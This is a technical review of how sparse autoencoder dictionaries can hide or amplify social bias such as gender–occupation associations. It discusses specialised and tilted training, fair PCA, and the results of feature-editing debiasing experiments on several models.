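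A dictionary can nearly lose a rare concept that is correlated with a common one. Suppose that 30% of texts are about women and 1% are about nurses, of whom 80% are women. By the formula from the nurse example, the best single latent is $0.03n+1.00g$. Its value is 0.03 for a male nurse, 1.00 for a woman in any other job and 1.03 for a female nurse. The latent combines the little that remains of the nurse concept with the concept of a woman. Male nurses make up only 0.2% of texts, so they barely affect the loss.

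In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) try to control directly how often latents are active. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups, gives each group a target frequency, and adjusts each latent's bias during training until it is active about that often. They prove that a simpler version of the method recovers every concept if the activations follow their statistical model.

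Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test on artificial data with 128 concepts, each present in about 9% of samples. When the target frequencies ranged from 0.1% to 50%, the method recovered all 128 concepts. When they ranged only from 0.1% to 1%, it recovered five (3.9%). On the same data, TopK recovered 98.4% with 20 latents active and 23.4% with 50.

All the concepts in this test were equally common, so the drop from 100% to 3.9% doesn't show that dictionaries neglect rare concepts. The failing dictionaries had latents that were active too rarely to match the concepts they needed to represent. The test does show that an assumption about frequency can almost entirely determine what a dictionary finds. An experiment with unequal frequencies could test whether a frequency range that excludes the rarest concepts would cause a dictionary to miss only those.

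Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive an optimal dictionary for an idealised case and show that it generally fails to recover the true concepts unless very few are present at a time. In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The base model stores the second and third as opposite ends of one dimension, so the activation keeps only the difference between them, 0.2. The dictionary then assigns the three concepts strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the second concept appear weaker than the first, although it is the strongest, and removes the third entirely.

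If a model stored "nurse" and "male" at opposite ends of one dimension, both a dense probe and a dictionary latent would give "nurse" a lower value for male nurses. The activation along that dimension is the difference between the two strengths, so a value of 0.2 could come from strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 or from 0.2 and 0, and neither method could distinguish the two cases. The dictionary would inherit this bias from the model, because the activations it is trained on no longer contain the separate strengths.

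To improve recovery, Cui and colleagues give less weight to error in dimensions that many concepts share. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average score of the latents' labels by 3.8 percentage points, with gains in all 12 layers at the stronger of two settings.

This reweighting does not favour rare concepts or small groups. The theory assumes that all concepts are equally common and independent of one another, so hedging between correlated concepts and neglect of rare ones cannot arise in it. In practice, the researchers use variance to estimate how few concepts share a dimension, and give more weight to dimensions that vary more. A dimension used mainly by a rare concept varies little, so this weighting could make neglect worse. Tilted training, which gives more weight to activations that the dictionary reconstructs poorly, is better suited to the problem.

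### When one group has a higher reconstruction error

Equal numbers of texts would not guarantee equal treatment. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found this with principal component analysis, the compression method that gave unequal errors for two ethnicity groups in the earlier text experiment. They compressed photographs of faces from 1,764 pixel values to a few dimensions and compared the average error for men and women.

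Women's faces had a higher reconstruction error than men's. At 20 dimensions, the gap was up to about 10% of the total error. It remained when the researchers sampled men and women with equal probability, so unequal numbers of photographs could not fully explain it. In a set of credit records, they found a similar gap between people with more and less education.

A group can have a high error for two reasons. Its members may vary in more ways, so that any compression to the same size would lose more, or the shared compression may serve the other group at its expense. To separate these, Samadi and colleagues subtract the error that the group would have under the best compression made for that group alone. For a group's data $Y$, its shared reconstruction $Z$ and its own best reconstruction $\hat Y$, the loss is

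$$\mathrm{loss}(Y,Z)=\lVert Y-Z\rVert^2-\lVert Y-\hat Y\rVert^2.$$

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) gave women a much higher average loss on this measure too, so greater variety among women's faces did not account for the whole gap. Fair PCA instead minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses. The researchers prove that the two losses are equal at the best solution, and that an efficient algorithm can match that loss with at most one extra dimension. On the face data, the shared loss was roughly midway between the two original losses, which was an improvement for women but made the loss higher for men.

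The same subtraction would be useful for dictionaries. A higher reconstruction error on African American English, for example, could mean that those texts are harder to compress, or that training assigned the dictionary's latents to other texts. The figure to subtract would be the error of another dictionary of the same size, trained only on the African American English texts.

The fair criterion applies directly to the single-latent nurse example, since the best latent there is simply the first principal component without centring. One latent could rebuild either group perfectly if trained on it alone, so each group's loss equals its error. In the original example, with 30% female and 10% male nurses, those errors were 0.42 for men and 0.01 for women. Applying the criterion moves the latent to

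$$\frac{2n+g}{\sqrt5}$$

and gives both groups an error of 0.20. The average error over the corpus rises from 0.046 to 0.080.

Making the errors equal has closed the coverage gap but only reduced the association gap from 0.65 to 0.45, because the latent's value is still 0.89 for men and 1.34 for women. A second latent could close both gaps, as long as the sparsity penalty did not then replace hedging with absorption.

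## Do dictionaries trained for a subdomain or a sensitive attribute avoid the problem?

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that some specialised dictionaries could represent minority dialects and under-represented groups better. They also warn in their ethics statement about such dictionaries amplifying bias, and both could be true. Choosing the training text makes a dictionary more likely to use additional latents for a rare concept, but it also changes which concepts occur together in that text.

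### Choosing the training text

Muhamed and colleagues make a specialised dictionary by taking a few seed examples from the subdomain and searching a much larger corpus for similar text. In their physics experiment, they expanded 9,200 seed tokens from research papers to 13.9 million tokens of OpenWebText, about 1,500 for each seed token. They also made a dictionary for toxic language from 4,072 seed tokens.

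They compared several search methods. BM25 ranks documents by how often they contain the seeds' words, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. Dense retrieval uses a neural network, here Contriever, to turn the seeds and each document into vectors, then picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seeds'. It can find passages that cover the same subject in different words.

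TracIn uses the general dictionary's own training loss $L$. A candidate document $z$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z'),$$

where $z'$ stands for the seeds and $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the dictionary's weights raises the loss fastest. A high score means that a training step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the seeds. Muhamed and colleagues used BM25 or dense retrieval to narrow OpenWebText down to 1%, then reranked that part with TracIn.

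The resulting dictionaries were compared by how well Gemma still predicted physics text when its activations were replaced with each dictionary's reconstructions. At similar sparsity, dense retrieval gave better results than BM25, and reranking helped a little more. All of these beat further training on unfiltered OpenWebText. But the BM25 dictionary did poorly on physics text in a different format, a set of instructions and answers. So did a dictionary trained repeatedly on the seed papers themselves, which may have learned the papers' layout along with the physics.

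A dictionary can therefore pick up incidental properties of the text chosen for it, possibly including the balance of men and women. For their experiment on gender bias, Muhamed and colleagues used just five biographies as seeds to search for millions of tokens of similar text. They don't describe the people in those biographies. If someone draws five biographies at random from equal numbers of men's and women's, there is a 38% chance that at least four will be about people of the same gender.

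A retriever can add a skew even when the seeds are balanced. If Contriever places "nurse" slightly closer to passages about women, more passages about male nurses will fall below the cut-off and be left out of the dictionary's training data. TracIn's selection depends instead on the general dictionary's errors. If that dictionary reconstructs male nurses badly, seeds about male nurses will produce large gradients, and TracIn should select more text that reduces those errors. This correction would not happen if the seeds included no male nurses. Counting men and women in the retrieved text would be an easy check for skew, but Muhamed and colleagues report no such count.

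### What fine-tuning keeps and what it changes

The specialised dictionary starts from the general dictionary's weights, and some of the general features can survive the extra training. Muhamed and colleagues trained their physics dictionary for another 1,000 steps and published labels for its latents from before and after. Latent 0 responded to the digit "0" in citations both times, but latent 7 switched from commas and quotation marks to the word "by" where it introduces a variable. If a general "nurse" latent responded more strongly to women, it would begin fine-tuning with that gap, and training would remove the gap only if doing so lowered the loss on the new text.

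The new text can also strengthen a correlation. Suppose that half the people described in a general corpus are women, that 1% are nurses, and that 80% of the nurses are women. The correlation between being a nurse and being a woman is

$$\frac{P(\text{both})-P(n)P(f)}{\sqrt{P(n)(1-P(n))\,P(f)(1-P(f))}}=\frac{0.008-0.005}{\sqrt{0.01\cdot0.99\cdot0.5\cdot0.5}}\approx0.06,$$

where $P(n)$ is the share of nurses and $P(f)$ the share of women. Now suppose a search retrieves biographies of nurses and professors in equal numbers, and that 80% of the nurses and 40% of the professors are women. The same formula gives 0.41. Nurses are no more likely to be women than before, but they now make up half the corpus, so a dictionary short of latents would gain much more from hedging.

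These numbers are invented, and the result depends on what else the search retrieves. In a corpus of nurses only, the dictionary could put "nurse" into its constant bias vector, and nothing in training would favor linking it to gender. Similarly, a dictionary for a sensitive attribute might be trained on a corpus of toxic text, which may mention some religious or ethnic groups mainly as targets of abuse. A latent for one of those groups could then also encode particular insults, even if the base model represents the group and the insults separately.

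Fine-tuning can also make a dictionary worse at everything outside the subdomain. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, compared it with a method that leaves the general dictionary unchanged. They trained a small second dictionary, with 1,024 latents, to predict the general dictionary's reconstruction error on text from the new domain, then added the two outputs together. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese open model, and a domain of United Nations debates, the dictionaries explained these shares of the variance:

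| Dictionary | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| General, fully fine-tuned on the debates | 51.5% | 85.0% |
| General plus second dictionary | 71.9% | 77.4% |

Full fine-tuning turned a gap of about 3 points in favour of general text into one of 34 points in favour of the debates. If the two kinds of text were two dialects, fine-tuning would have replaced a small coverage gap against one with a much larger gap against the other. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each domain, while Muhamed and colleagues used 14 million at most, so the Muhamed dictionaries probably lost less coverage of general text. We can't tell how much less, because Muhamed and colleagues tested them only on text from the chosen subdomain.

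The second dictionary avoids this forgetting but preserves any bias in the general one. The old latents don't change, so a "nurse" latent with an association gap still has it, and the new latents learn only what the old ones missed.

### Tilted training

Within the subdomain, the ordinary loss still favours whatever is common there. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples with

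$$\tilde L(t)=\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right).$$

Here $L_i$ is the usual loss on example $i$, including the sparsity penalty, and $t$ is the tilt. The formula approaches the average loss as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest single loss in the batch as $t$ becomes very large. Between these extremes, the training step weights each example's gradient in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$.

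Suppose that 99 tokens in a batch have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 2. With the ordinary average, that one token has 1% of the influence. Its share rises to 2.7% at a tilt of 1, 60% at a tilt of 5 and 99.6% at a tilt of 10. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At 500, a loss difference of 0.02 would give the token the same 99.6% share.

The first test of tilting used a model with a million parameters that writes children's stories, and dictionaries with only 64 latents. Tilting reduced the reconstruction error on rare tokens and made it more even, but slightly raised the average error. Some latents became very specific, such as one for the word "an" when it introduces something new in a story. Others became broad, such as one for simple children's narratives. The paper describes a tradeoff in which tilted dictionaries detect more rare concepts but give less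 precise control over each one.

In the physics experiment, a token counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most strongly in the model's output. The specialised dictionary covered more rare tokens than one trained further on unfiltered text, and many of these were physics terms. Tilting shifted coverage further towards rare tokens. It also produced labels that better predicted when a latent would be active, perhaps only because broader latents are easier to describe. Specialisation without tilting did not improve the labels.

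This method's main weakness for bias is that it gives the most weight to badly reconstructed tokens, which may not come from badly reconstructed groups. A garbled web address can have a huge loss and dominate the training step, while a dialect whose tokens are all slightly worse than average gets little extra weight. Fair PCA compares average losses for named groups. The two methods agree in the simplest case, the earlier example of a single latent for nurses. All texts about the same group have the same activation there, so a very large tilt leads to the same latent as the fair criterion and leaves the same association gap.

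Muhamed and colleagues also argue theoretically that tilting makes a dictionary more interpretable when the data consist of a large group and a small one. They measure interpretability by how many bits it takes to record which latents are active, treating a shorter description as easier to interpret. They assume that tilting makes latents much less active on the small group and only slightly more active on the large one.

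Their numerical example has 900 points in the large group, where the chance that a latent is active rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and 100 in the small group, where it falls from 0.50 to 0.10. They calculate a saving of 25.2 bits per latent, but they use an increase of 0.031 bits per point for the large group when the correct figure is 0.060. With that correction, each latent needs about 1.2 more bits instead of fewer. The inequality behind the example still holds, but the benefit depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

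### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The best-known result for specialised dictionaries comes from an experiment on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by profession and gender. The experiment uses SHIFT, a method that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced to remove unwanted signals from a classifier. Muhamed and colleagues used the same set-up and trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell nurses from professors. In the training set, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so the classifier could label every example correctly from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

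SHIFT first estimates how much each latent contributes to the classifier's answers. A person then decides which important latents are unrelated to profession, sets those to zero, and may retrain the classifier on the same biased data. In the original experiment, the researchers found 67 important latents in a general dictionary and judged 55 of them unrelated to profession. One of those 55 latents promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.

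Muhamed and colleagues started with general dictionaries of 32,768 latents for several parts of every layer, trained on two billion tokens of the Pile. They used the five seed biographies and dense retrieval to collect another eight million tokens from the Pile, and fine-tuned all the dictionaries once on that text, without tilting. To imitate a dictionary that lacks many relevant concepts, they also cut the general dictionaries to their first 4,096 latents and fine-tuned those on the same text.

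The table gives accuracy on the test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
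| General dictionary | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised dictionary | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| Cut-down general | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Cut-down specialised | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| Cut-down general, classifier retrained | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Cut-down specialised, classifier retrained | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |
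| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The abstract of the published paper by Muhamed and colleagues reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy. That figure is the percentage-point difference between 76.0% and 88.5%, and the relative increase is 16%. After retraining, the advantage shrinks to half a point, so specialisation matters mostly for someone who can't or doesn't want to retrain the classifier. Specialisation matters much more for the cut-down dictionaries, where it raises worst-group accuracy by about 30 points both before and after retraining.

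One of the published numbers can't be right if all three columns describe the same predictions. For a female professor or a male nurse, the classifier gets the profession right exactly when its answer doesn't match the person's gender. With four groups of equal size, the average accuracy for these two groups, in percent, must therefore be

$$\text{profession accuracy}-\text{gender accuracy}+50.$$

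The average accuracy for female professors and male nurses comes to 84.5% with the general dictionary and 86.8% with the specialised one. The worse of the two groups can't exceed their average, so the specialised dictionary's worst-group accuracy can be at most 86.8%, but the table lists 88.5%. Every other row is consistent with this limit. The worst-group figure may come from a separate run, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. If the first two columns are correct, the specialised dictionary improves worst-group accuracy by at most 10.8 points and the two groups' average by 2.3 points.

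The comparison may also be uneven in how the researchers chose which latents to remove. SHIFT was meant for cases where no data separates gender from profession. Muhamed and colleagues used such data to choose latents automatically instead of relying on human judgement. They ranked latents by their contribution to predicting gender on the balanced set, tried removing between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set.

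However, Muhamed and colleagues' six figures for the general dictionary, before and after retraining, are identical to those in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where people judged the latents by hand. It looks as though they carried these figures over. If so, they used labels and tuned the number of latents for the specialised dictionary but not for the general one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also reports a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for the general dictionary with 55 automatically chosen latents. But that figure fails the same arithmetic check, because another group would need an accuracy above 100%, so we can't use it to compare the two dictionaries on equal terms.

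The experiment also lacks a control for the extra training. Muhamed and colleagues compared the specialised dictionaries with a general dictionary that had no further training, whereas the comparison dictionary in their physics experiment had been trained further on unfiltered text. This matters most for the cut-down dictionaries, because removing seven eighths of the latents damages a dictionary, and eight million tokens of almost any text might repair some of the damage. Fine-tuning on a random eight million tokens from the Pile would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing relevant text.

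Even so, the specialised dictionary seems to represent gender in more detail. On the biographies, 908 of its latents were active above a set threshold, compared with 602 in the general dictionary. The newly important latents responded to gendered pronouns and names, and to professions such as nursing. Some of this information had previously been in the reconstruction error, where switching off latents could not remove it.

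Having more latents for gender makes it easier to remove gender only if one can find nearly all of them. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an automated version of SHIFT on four pairs of professions. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved,

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{original}}},$$

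where $A$ is profession accuracy on balanced data. For nurses and professors, eight dictionaries with different random seeds scored 0.021 together. A single dictionary with as many latents as the eight combined scored 0.047. Eight dictionaries that each learned the errors of those before them scored 0.066. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that dictionaries with different seeds contain several similar latents for gender, so removing only 20 leaves others in place.

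On this scale, the profession accuracies in the table above correspond to 0.86 for the general dictionary and 0.91 for the specialised one. Both experiments used Pythia-70M, but Gadgil and colleagues edited one layer and removed 20 latents, while Muhamed and colleagues edited every layer and could remove up to 200. These choices evidently affect the result far more than specialisation does.

A good score means that someone can switch off gender and keep most of what the classifier needs to recognise professions. None of these results measures an association gap, so they don't show whether the remaining "nurse" latents respond more strongly to women than the model's own representation of nursing does. The specialised dictionary might have amplified that association in some latents and still scored well, if the classifier didn't rely on them or if they were among those removed. To find out,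 researchers would have to compare the same latents with a dense probe before and after fine-tuning.

### Dictionaries for medical text

Specialised dictionaries have developed furthest in medicine, where errors about groups of people can do real harm. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should stop trying to build one dictionary for everything. They trained dictionaries on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of similar size.

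The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. O'Neill and colleagues also found that these dictionaries left less error that a linear function of the activation could predict. Such error may contain concepts that a dictionary could have learned but didn't. The example latents from the medical dictionaries include one for taste sensations and one for infectious mononucleosis, while those from Gemma Scope include latents for "often" and for "a" and "an".

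In these results, the dictionaries describe medical text better on average, but the evaluation doesn't break the average down by patient group. This omission is important because about 94% of the questions come from a single collection of medical entrance exams, and exam questions tend to describe textbook patients. One latent is labeled "femur in orthopedic injuries", and the label has a perfect score for predicting when the latent is active. One of the two passages given for it reads "An elderly woman sustained a fracture of the femur following a fall". If most exam questions about broken hips concern elderly women, the latent could respond more strongly to them than to young men with the same injury. The score would not reveal this, because it only measures whether the latent is active.

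A medical dictionary could nevertheless avoid some errors of a general one. Besides the "vehicle maintenance" latent, Ahsan and Wallace found one labelled as highway development that responded to blood vessels and dialysis in hospital notes, apparently because "bypass" is used in both subjects. Relabelling a general dictionary, as they did, takes much less compute than training a new one, but it can't separate two concepts that share a latent, such as race and cocaine use.

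Later work has begun to use specialised latents in practical systems, which adds new places for bias to enter. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes dictionaries for medical search, trained on the vectors that a text encoder produces for queries and documents. The dictionaries learn both to reconstruct those vectors and to match each query to its relevant documents. The researchers tested three encoders on six datasets and found that the latents remained interpretable outside the domain they were trained on. But if most documents marked as relevant to a disease concern one group of patients, training on those matches could strengthen the link between the disease and that group.

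*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses dictionary concepts while fine-tuning a clinical model to suppress signals that come from how staff write notes rather than from the patient's condition. This works best if the dictionary has separate latents for the two. If one latent combines a style of note-taking with a group of patients, suppressing it will affect both.

### Better coverage against stronger correlations

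The best evidence that specialisation can help an under-served group comes from work on Russian text. Koriagin and colleagues trained a general dictionary for Qwen on mostly English web pages. It explained 71.9% of the variance on general text but only 45.5% on Russian. Adding 1,024 latents trained on its errors raised the Russian figure to 72.5% and left the general one unchanged. With a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between general and Russian text was under 2 points to begin with, and the same method raised the Russian figure from 65.7% to 71.3%.

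Specialisation can concentrate correlations as a matter of arithmetic, but no comparable measurement exists of how much this changes the latents. The effect depends on how many latents the dictionary has to spare. A dictionary that covers fewer subjects has more latents for each, which should reduce hedging but create more opportunities for absorption. The Russian result doesn't show which effect is stronger, because a dictionary can reconstruct text about a group very well even if its latents respond to a concept differently in that text than elsewhere.

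The case for specialisation is therefore stronger for coverage gaps than for association gaps. But someone who trains a specialised dictionary can choose training text that weakens a correlation. In the invented corpus of nurses and professors, retrieving equal numbers of men and women for each profession would reduce the correlation between nursing and gender from 0.41 to zero. This would require a retriever that finds enough examples of male nurses, and labels or another reliable way to recognise them.

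## Does editing biased features reduce bias or increase it?

People use dictionaries to change models as well as to study them. They might switch off a latent for gender or raise one for impartiality, hoping to make the output fairer. An edit acts on everything the latent represents, including concepts that its label leaves out. For example, Ahsan and Wallace's edit to Gemma's latent for Black patients may also have added the concepts of incarceration and cocaine use.

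The invented nurse example shows how an impure latent can make an edit unfair. In that example, the base model represents nursing with a strength of 1 for men and women alike. Suppose someone wants to hide people's occupation, so they switch off the "nurse" latent and leave the rest of the activation alone. How much of the nurse component remains depends on the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Male nurse | Female nurse |
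|---|---|---|
| Two latents, one for each concept | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One latent, with hedging | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Two latents, full absorption | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Switching off the hedged latent removes almost all of the occupation signal for women but leaves 42% of it for men. With absorption, the edit works only on men. In both cases, the edit creates a difference between the groups that the model did not have.

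A dictionary amplifies a bias if its latent has a larger association gap than the base model before any edit, while an edit amplifies a bias if it makes the model's output more biased. An edit can do this when the latent is impure, but also when someone chooses a clean latent badly or changes it too much. The experiments below mostly measure outputs, so they are evidence about edits.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

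To edit through a dictionary, a researcher encodes the activation $h$ as latents $z$ and changes some of them to get $z'$. The simplest next step is to decode $z'$ and put the result in place of $h$. But this also discards the reconstruction error, which may contain information the model needs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps it:

$$h' = h + D(z'-z),$$

where $D$ is the matrix of directions that the latents write.

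Only this version isolates the effect of the edit. When the latents are unchanged ($z'=z$), the formula returns $h$ exactly, whereas the simpler method returns the reconstruction. In the hedged nurse dictionary, the reconstruction gives a male nurse a female component of 0.49 before any edit. If the model then described him differently, a researcher using the simpler method might wrongly attribute the change to the edited latent.

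Keeping the error has a cost when the aim is to remove a bias. Along any probe direction $w$, the edited activation reads

$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot h + w\cdot D(z'-z),$$

so any part of the association gap that lies in the reconstruction error survives. The edited activation may also be unlike anything the model normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend further controls, such as making an unrelated change of the same size and using replacement values that occur naturally.

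They also describe a case where an edit works through a pathway the model does not normally use. The edited direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the direction turns on the inactive part and alters the answer. So even if switching off a latent makes the output fairer, the original bias may not have passed through that latent.

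### Steering Claude's features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features from a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, all related to social bias or political ideology. To steer, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. This multiple, the steering factor, ranged from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, Claude's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed little for any of the 29 features, but it dropped sharply outside that range.

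Within the range, they measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine types of social bias. As they raised a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10%. The unintended effect on age bias was larger, with that score rising by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in passages about age bias.

Political features behaved similarly. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

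Anthropic concludes that the passages that activate a feature don't reliably predict what steering it will do. Feature labels describe topics, so steering the feature labeled "gender bias awareness" could make Claude either more or less biased.

Raising two other features did reduce bias. Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age score by 17%, without reducing accuracy. Raising "neutrality and impartiality" lowered the bias scores in all nine categories, though possibly with a slight loss of accuracy.

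A change in how Claude answers questions in general could explain part of both results. Many BBQ questions have "can't be determined" as the right answer, so a feature that makes Claude readier to name a person could raise several bias scores at once, and one that makes it more cautious could lower them all. This could happen even if the dictionary represented gender and age perfectly separately. In early tests, the researchers also found off-target effects when they used prompts to influence Claude's political answers. These were about as large as the off-target effects of steering, so such effects can occur without a dictionary.

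The study therefore shows that an edit can amplify a bias, including one it wasn't aimed at, but not whether the dictionary had amplified that bias before the edit. The figures are noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers.

### Removing gender from image search

The clearest case of a debiasing edit that made things worse involves images. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that a search can rank photographs by how well they match a phrase. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on CLIP's image vectors and used it to try to remove gender from them.

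They then ran searches and compared the gender mix of the top 500 results with that of the whole collection. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match and grows the more they differ. If half the people in a collection were women, a value of 0.114 would mean the results were split roughly 73–27 between the genders.

The standard edit, masking, subtracts what the chosen latents contribute to the vector:

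$$x' = x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i d_i,$$

where $S$ is a set of 16 latents and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes. This keeps the reconstruction error, so poor reconstruction can't explain the results. To choose the latents, Bărbălau and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict gender from all of them and took those with the largest weights.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the mean divergence was 0.114 with no edit and 0.260 after this edit, which is a split of about 83–17 by the same conversion. The edit was meant to remove gender, but it seems to have made the results much more skewed.

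However, the uncertainty is large. Bărbălau and colleagues repeated the procedure on five splits of the data and reported 0.260 ± 0.154, a range of 0.106 to 0.414 that just includes the unedited value. A second measure, based on the most over-represented gender, rose from 0.294 ± 0.008 to 0.574 ± 0.179. These ranges don't overlap, so this is stronger evidence of an increase. But both measures use the same five splits, so they don't confirm the increase independently.

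The spread is also a practical problem, because an edit might barely change the skew or more than triple it, depending on which sample of photographs someone used to choose the latents. Without an edit, the divergence varied by only 0.006.

Bărbălau and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the latents. One method selected the latents whose activity best tracked how well a photograph matched "a photo of a male" or "a photo of a female". Another, Stylist, selected those whose distribution of values differed most between photographs of men and photographs of women.

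| Latents chosen by | Edit | KL divergence | Worst-group ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Probe weights | Masking | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Match with captions | Masking | 0.101 | 0.748 |
| Stylist | Masking | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Projection, separate directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | Projection, one combined direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Each group, such as blonde women, has a score for how well the edited vectors still identify hair colour, and the last column shows the lowest of these scores. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

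With the same dictionary, photographs and masking formula, the choice of 16 latents determined whether the skew roughly doubled or halved. The increase therefore came from the edit rather than from the dictionary alone. One possible reason for the poor choice is that a probe's weights reflect how useful each latent is alongside the others. If several latents carry the same information about gender, the probe can divide the weight among them. It can also give a large weight to a latent that carries little gender information but corrects errors from the rest.

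Probe weights can be a good guide to which latents to mask. On FairFace, a demographically balanced collection, masking the latents selected this way reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.057 for searches such as "violent person". So a selection rule that works on one collection can fail on another.

The 0.061 from Stylist isn't a clear success either. The masked vectors were barely better than chance at identifying hair colour in the worst group. If a search for blond hair returned people at random, its results would have the same gender mix as the collection and a divergence near zero. Some of the apparent gain in fairness could therefore come from the search failing to pick out blond hair.

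Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the latents don't represent "male" and "female" alone, but mixtures such as "human + male" and "human + female". Removing such a latent also removes human characteristics such as hair. Their own method combines the directions that the chosen latents read, $e_i$, into one:

$$v=\sum_{i\in S}w_i e_i,\qquad x'=x-\frac{v\cdot x}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

The weights $w_i$ come from a gender classifier. If one latent represents $c+m$ and another represents $c-m$, where $c$ is the shared human part and $m$ is gender, opposite weights cancel $c$ and leave only $m$. Combining latents this way reduced the skew by about 30% and kept almost all the information about hair. The mixed latents would be an impurity much like hedging, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mixture came from the dictionary or was already in CLIP. Bărbălau and colleagues also leave open what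 they call the "whac-a-mole dilemma", in which reducing one bias increases another.

### Choosing latents in language models

Hegde (2024), *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, is an early report of success with text. Hegde argues that dictionaries can find the components responsible for gender bias and help reduce it without retraining, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the reduction.

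Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether such edits also damage a model's ability to recognise demographic groups. They asked Gemma-2-9B to label 41 professions by gender, race or level of education, and to label names by gender or race. A good edit would weaken the stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at the names. They measured bias by comparing the distribution of the model's labels, $P$, with a reference distribution, $R$:

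$$KL(P\Vert R)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

For gender and race, the reference gave every group an equal share. For education, it came from US labour statistics.

Shan and Mueller chose latents either by attribution, which estimates a latent's effect on the model's answer, or by how closely the latent's activity correlated with a group. Switching off latents chosen by attribution reduced gender and race stereotypes about professions while preserving accuracy on names. In one case, bias fell by 6% and accuracy on names rose slightly.

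For education, editing with the same method amplified the bias through what Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse", and latents chosen by correlation worked better. As with CLIP, the dictionary contained latents useful for reducing the bias, but the selection method that worked for one attribute was harmful for another.

### Generated images, reward models and medical advice

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, edited the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They trained dictionaries on the Bias in Bios biographies. For each profession $P$, they subtracted the latents' average for women from their average for men to get $\Delta_P$, then moved the activation by

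$$h'=h+D(\gamma\Delta_P),$$

with a small negative $\gamma$. This edit keeps the reconstruction error.

They generated ten images of "a person" in each of 83 professions and measured the share belonging to the more common gender, averaged over professions. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this average fell from 85.2% to 83.5%. The drop equals 14 of the 830 images, or about one standard error if the images are independent. If each image were equally likely to show either gender, the average would still be about 62%, because ten images seldom split evenly.

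For SDXL, a larger version, the skew fell by more than 6%, but a standard score for image quality dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. The edited SDXL also made occasional mistakes when a prompt specified a man or a woman, while the unedited model made none in the test.

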